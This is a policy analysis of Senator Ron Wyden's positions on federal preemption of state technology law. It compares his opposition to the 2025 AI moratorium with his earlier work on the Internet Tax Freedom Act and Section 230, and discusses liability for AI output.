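The main objection to a federal floor is that companies must obey both the federal rule and every stricter state rule. The Chamber argued in its letter on the American Privacy Rights Act that a national law without strong preemption would leave a patchwork of privacy laws that small businesses might find "impossible" to comply with. It cited an estimate that such a patchwork would cost the economy $1 trillion, including $200 billion for small businesses. More than 100 state and local chambers of commerce urged Congress to advance the SECURE Data Act.

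State attorneys general and other state privacy regulators opposed that bill in their *SECURE Data Act Letter* (2026). In a passage quoted by FindKnowDo's *State Attorneys General Oppose Federal Data Privacy Bill*, they asked for "a floor, not a ceiling" so that states could adapt quickly to new technology. They argued that a ceiling would leave privacy law "frozen in time" until Congress amended it, as Bloomberg Government's *California Among a Dozen States Opposing Federal Privacy Bill* reports. S. 2164 supports their point about speed, since its rules could take four years to come into force and the FTC would have to review them only once every five years.

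The attorneys general have a good argument for letting states require more than Congress does. It is less convincing where a state requires much the same thing in a different form. The New York employer, for example, would test the same software for bias under two sets of rules, and the extra paperwork may protect nobody. Congress could reduce this duplication without preempting state law by letting one assessment satisfy both sets of rules, but S. 2164 only directs regulators to coordinate. Its thresholds would exempt most small businesses from the federal assessment, though, so the Chamber's concern about small businesses applies less to S. 2164 than to a general privacy law.

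### What Wyden might trade away

A senator's own bill is better evidence of the law he wants than his vote on another senator's amendment or his cosponsorship of a bill such as S. 3557. Wyden put a no-preemption clause in his 2019, 2021 and 2025 bills. Democrats controlled the Senate in 2021 but not in 2019 or 2025, so the clause was not just a response to Cruz's moratorium or to a Republican majority.

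But neither the Algorithmic Accountability Act nor the Mind Your Own Business Act has become law. LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) shows no action on S. 2164 after the Senate referred it to committee, and the related House bill, H.R. 5511, went to committee in September 2025. All of S. 2164's sponsors are Democrats, so Wyden has not yet had to give up section 11 to win Republican support.

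If the bill ever came close to passing, Wyden might have to decide whether to accept some preemption of state law. The bill would probably need some Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and the Chamber of Commerce wants full preemption in any federal privacy law. Wyden might refuse, or he might give up some state power in return for tougher federal rules or a right for individuals to sue. Cantwell led the opposition to the moratorium a year after co-writing a privacy bill that would have overridden some state laws. Wyden's bills don't show whether he would accept a similar bargain.

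## Earlier laws by Wyden that limit the states

Wyden's bills since 2019 have left state law in force, but two laws he wrote in the 1990s with Christopher Cox, then a Republican congressman from California, restrict the states. The Internet Tax Freedom Act stops them from taxing internet access, and Section 230 stops them from holding websites liable for much of what users post. Supporters of the AI moratorium cited the tax law as their precedent.

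### The Internet Tax Freedom Act

Wyden introduced the Senate bill, S. 442, on March 13, 1997, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's report on it, *Internet Tax Freedom Act* (1998). He first proposed an "indefinite moratorium" on state and local taxes on electronic commerce, with exceptions such as taxes on net income. The committee voted 14 to 5 for a version that would have ended the moratorium on January 1, 2004. Congress shortened the moratorium to three years and passed it in October 1998 as part of a large spending act.

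The Act barred states and localities from imposing three kinds of tax, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2016). The first was new taxes on internet access, such as a sales tax on a customer's monthly bill. The second was "multiple" taxes, so two states could not both tax the same online sale unless one gave credit for the other's tax. The third was "discriminatory" taxes, such as a higher rate on a book from a shop's website than on the same book in the shop. States could still tax online sales on the same terms as other sales.

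A grandfather clause let states keep any tax on internet access that they had "imposed and enforced" before October 1998. Thirteen states qualified. By 2016 seven were still collecting such taxes, worth a combined $563 million a year.

Congress extended the moratorium eight times and made it stricter. In 2004 it brought DSL, an early form of broadband, under the ban, because some states had been taxing it as a telecommunications service. In 2007 it withdrew the grandfather protection from states that had repealed their taxes. A 2016 trade law made the ban permanent and gave the remaining states until June 30, 2020 to stop collecting their taxes. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that the ban could cost states and localities up to $6.5 billion a year, assuming all of them would otherwise have taxed internet access.

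Wyden pushed for much of this. The 2001 press release *Wyden, Cox Introduce New Internet Tax Bill* quotes him offering "an olive branch to the states", but he wanted to keep internet access free of "an arbitrary tax scheme". He introduced a bill to make the ban permanent in 2005 and cosponsored another in 2014. The Tax Justice Blog objected that the infant industry of 1998 "now has the car keys to the American economy". Wyden saw the law's success as a reason to keep it, and argued in his office's *Wyden Praises Permanent Ban on Internet Taxes* that Congress should make permanent something that "has stood the test of time".

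### The argument from the tax law

The AI moratorium is directly linked to the tax law. Thierer wrote about the Cox-Wyden bill in 1998, when he worked at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. He drew on the bill when he proposed an AI moratorium in 2024, according to the R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*. Americans for Tax Reform, an anti-tax group, also urged Congress to preempt AI regulation "like they did internet taxes".

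Thierer (2025), in *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium*, set out the fullest version of the argument, which has four steps:

1. AI services cross state lines, so Congress should set the terms of trade in them.
2. The industry is young, and early regulation could ruin its smaller companies.
3. States are proposing hundreds of different rules, which start-ups can't afford to follow.
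4. Congress may not be able to agree on a national framework yet, so it should pause new rules while it learns which ones are needed, much as it did with internet taxes.

Wyden made nearly the same argument in 1997. In *Statement on the Internet Tax Freedom Act*, he said that if there were ever a need to invoke Congress's power over interstate commerce, "this is it". He warned that a "crazy quilt" of taxes could irreparably harm the internet, and described a Portland entrepreneur who stayed offline for fear of 30,000 taxing jurisdictions. His main goal was "to give everyone time to step back and take a deep breath".

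The 1997 argument also had a weakness in its figure of 30,000, which included every jurisdiction that could tax the internet. The committee conceded in its report that a substantial portion of them had not done so. Thierer's count of AI bills had the same weakness in 2025, because it included many that would never become law.

Tim Kaine, then a city councilman in Richmond, Virginia, testified against Wyden's bill on behalf of the National League of Cities. He said that so few places taxed the internet that a moratorium was unnecessary, and warned that it would cost localities revenue and shift the burden of local taxes onto Main Street shops. Kaine is now a senator, and in 2025 he and Wyden both voted to strike the AI moratorium.

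### How far the reply succeeds

Opponents of the AI moratorium replied that the tax law was much narrower. O'Donoghue (2025), in *A Patchwork of State AI Regulation Is Bad. A Moratorium Is Worse*, contrasted its "narrow taxation issue" with a ban on state regulation of an entire sector. They were right about scope, since the tax law took one source of revenue from the states, while the moratorium would have suspended most of their AI-specific rules, on subjects including hiring, insurance and elections. The moratorium would also have suspended AI laws already in force, whereas the tax law let 13 states keep taxes they were already collecting.

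The reply is weaker where it relies on the lack of a federal standard. O'Donoghue called the moratorium "a prohibition, not preemption" and saw little precedent for it. Keesing and Sunderland (2025) suggested in *Critical Questions for the House Hearing Examining a Federal Restriction* that lawmakers ask witnesses for any precedent that had left "a legal vacuum" across a whole technology. The tax law is a partial precedent. Congress banned new state taxes on internet access without creating a federal one, and set up only an advisory commission. Anyone who supports that law therefore can't object on principle to every federal ban on state action that sets no federal standard.

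But the gap left by the tax law did less harm than a moratorium on state AI laws might. A state that can't tax internet access can raise the money another way, and customers pay less. If a state can't enforce its law on hiring software, a rejected applicant may lose a protection that no other law provides.

Supporters of the moratorium answered that general laws would still protect people. Thierer's *Testimony, Hearing on “AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership”* listed civil rights, product defect and consumer protection law among the remedies. The tax law worked similarly by letting states tax online trade as they taxed other trade. Equal treatment is easy to apply to a book, which is the same product in a shop or on a website, but harder to apply to New York City's bias audits. A city required to treat hiring software and human recruiters alike would have to audit both or neither.

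Alvarez also distinguished the tax law by its "sunset provision", or expiry date. This difference is small, because every version of the AI moratorium also had an expiry date and Congress eventually removed the tax law's. Erwin, who supported an AI moratorium, noted in *Senator Cruz Leads on AI* that the tax ban became permanent "once everyone was used to it". That history is a good reason to distrust a temporary ban on state AI laws, but Wyden is in a weak position to make this argument because he had wanted the tax ban to be indefinite from the start.

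### How Section 230 limits state law

Wyden was still in the House when he and Cox wrote Section 230. The House adopted their amendment 420 to 4 in August 1995, and it became law the next year. Its central rule is that no provider or user of an online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides.

Section 230(e)(3) applies this rule to the states. They may enforce "any State law that is consistent with this section", but "no liability may be imposed under any State or local law that is inconsistent" with it.

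Suppose a customer falsely claims on a review site that a restaurant poisoned her. Under state defamation law, a newspaper that printed the claim might have to pay damages. A suit against the review site would depend on treating the site as the publisher of the customer's words, which Section 230 forbids, so a court should dismiss it. The restaurant can still sue the customer. Section 230 overrides conflicting state law, so the state can't avoid this result by passing a stricter defamation law.

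The protection does not extend to a company's own conduct. In *Keynote Remarks*, Wyden (2023) gave the example of a family that sued over Snapchat's speed filter. The court allowed the claim because Snap had made the filter itself. In a later opinion article, quoted in Techdirt's *Ron Wyden Is Begging His Colleagues*, he wrote that a California state court had refused to apply Section 230 to certain design features of social media.

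Wyden has also welcomed the law's effect on states whose policies he opposes. In the 2023 speech he called Section 230 "the first line of defense" against Republican efforts in the states to shut down online discussion of abortion. Florida and Texas had passed laws to make platforms carry content they would otherwise remove, and he hoped the Supreme Court would find that those laws violated the First Amendment and were "being preempted by 230". These remarks are better evidence of his present views than a law from 1996. They show that two years before he voted against the AI moratorium, he was willing to see federal law override state technology laws.

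### Section 230 and AI output

Wyden does not want AI companies to have Section 230's protection for what their models produce. Wyden and Cox (2023) argued that the law does not protect anyone who creates content "even in part", and that applications such as ChatGPT create content by definition. Wyden repeated this view to KLCC in 2026.

The courts may disagree, since the opinion of a law's authors does not bind them. *Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI* (Swift, 2026) reported that it was still an open question in January whether a generative model creates its output or only hosts other people's material. The legal commentator Jess Miers has argued that Section 230 protects AI companies, and Techdirt's *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill* found her argument convincing.

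Suppose someone uses Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn a woman's photograph into a sexual image. If Section 230 covers the output, it could block her state-law claim against xAI and leave her to sue the user, who may be anonymous. If Wyden is right that it doesn't, Section 230 would not block the claim, though she would still have to prove it under state law. The House moratorium might have blocked the claim anyway, given how Cantwell's office read its effect on deepfake suits.

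In January 2026, after users had prompted Grok to make such images, Wyden said in Gizmodo's *Section 230 Doesn’t Cover Elon Musk’s Ass* that companies should be "held fully responsible" for the criminal and harmful results of what their chatbots generate. If the Justice Department would not act, he said, "States must step in to hold X and Musk accountable." These comments support state action on AI more directly than his comments to KLCC. But he was asking states to step in where federal enforcement had failed, so the comments don't show whether he would let states exceed a strong federal AI law.

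### The charge of inconsistency

Wyden's critics could fairly ask why he opposed a pause on state AI laws after using much the same argument for a pause on internet taxes. No record of anyone asking him this has turned up. KLCC's *Wyden remains in support of Section 230* (2026) covers Section 230 and his Algorithmic Accountability Act in one interview but does not mention the moratorium. Any explanation of how his positions fit together is therefore an inference.

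The simplest explanation for Wyden's 2025 vote is that the AI moratorium was broader than his earlier laws. A senator can consistently support a ban on one kind of tax, or on one kind of claim against websites, and oppose a ban on most state regulation of AI. But the same reasoning would also allow him to support a narrower AI moratorium, such as one limited to state licensing of AI models.

Wyden may also have cared about who remains responsible for harm. He told KLCC that under Section 230 "individuals would be personally responsible" for what they post, so the victim of a defamatory post still has someone to sue. The AI moratorium would have suspended many duties of AI companies without assigning them to anyone else. This explanation fits his comments on Grok but not the tax law, which had nothing to do with responsibility for harm.

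Wyden may have changed his mind about light regulation of new technology. In their 2023 article, he and Cox compared AI's arrival to the web's and warned that "reflexive political answers of the past will not suffice". Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which opposes preemption, went further in a coalition letter. It blamed Section 230 for letting platforms evade responsibility and warned that overriding state AI laws would "recreate the same dynamics that followed the passage of Section 230". Wyden can't easily agree, because he still defends Section 230 and worries that bills to repeal or alter it would reduce free speech.

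Most of Wyden's record suggests that he judges state laws by what they do rather than by a general rule about state power. He wanted the courts to strike down the Florida and Texas platform laws, but he praised California's Delete Act and asked other states to enforce their privacy laws. If so, despite opposing the moratorium, he might well support preempting a state AI law he dislikes, such as one that forced chatbots to repeat content he considers hateful.
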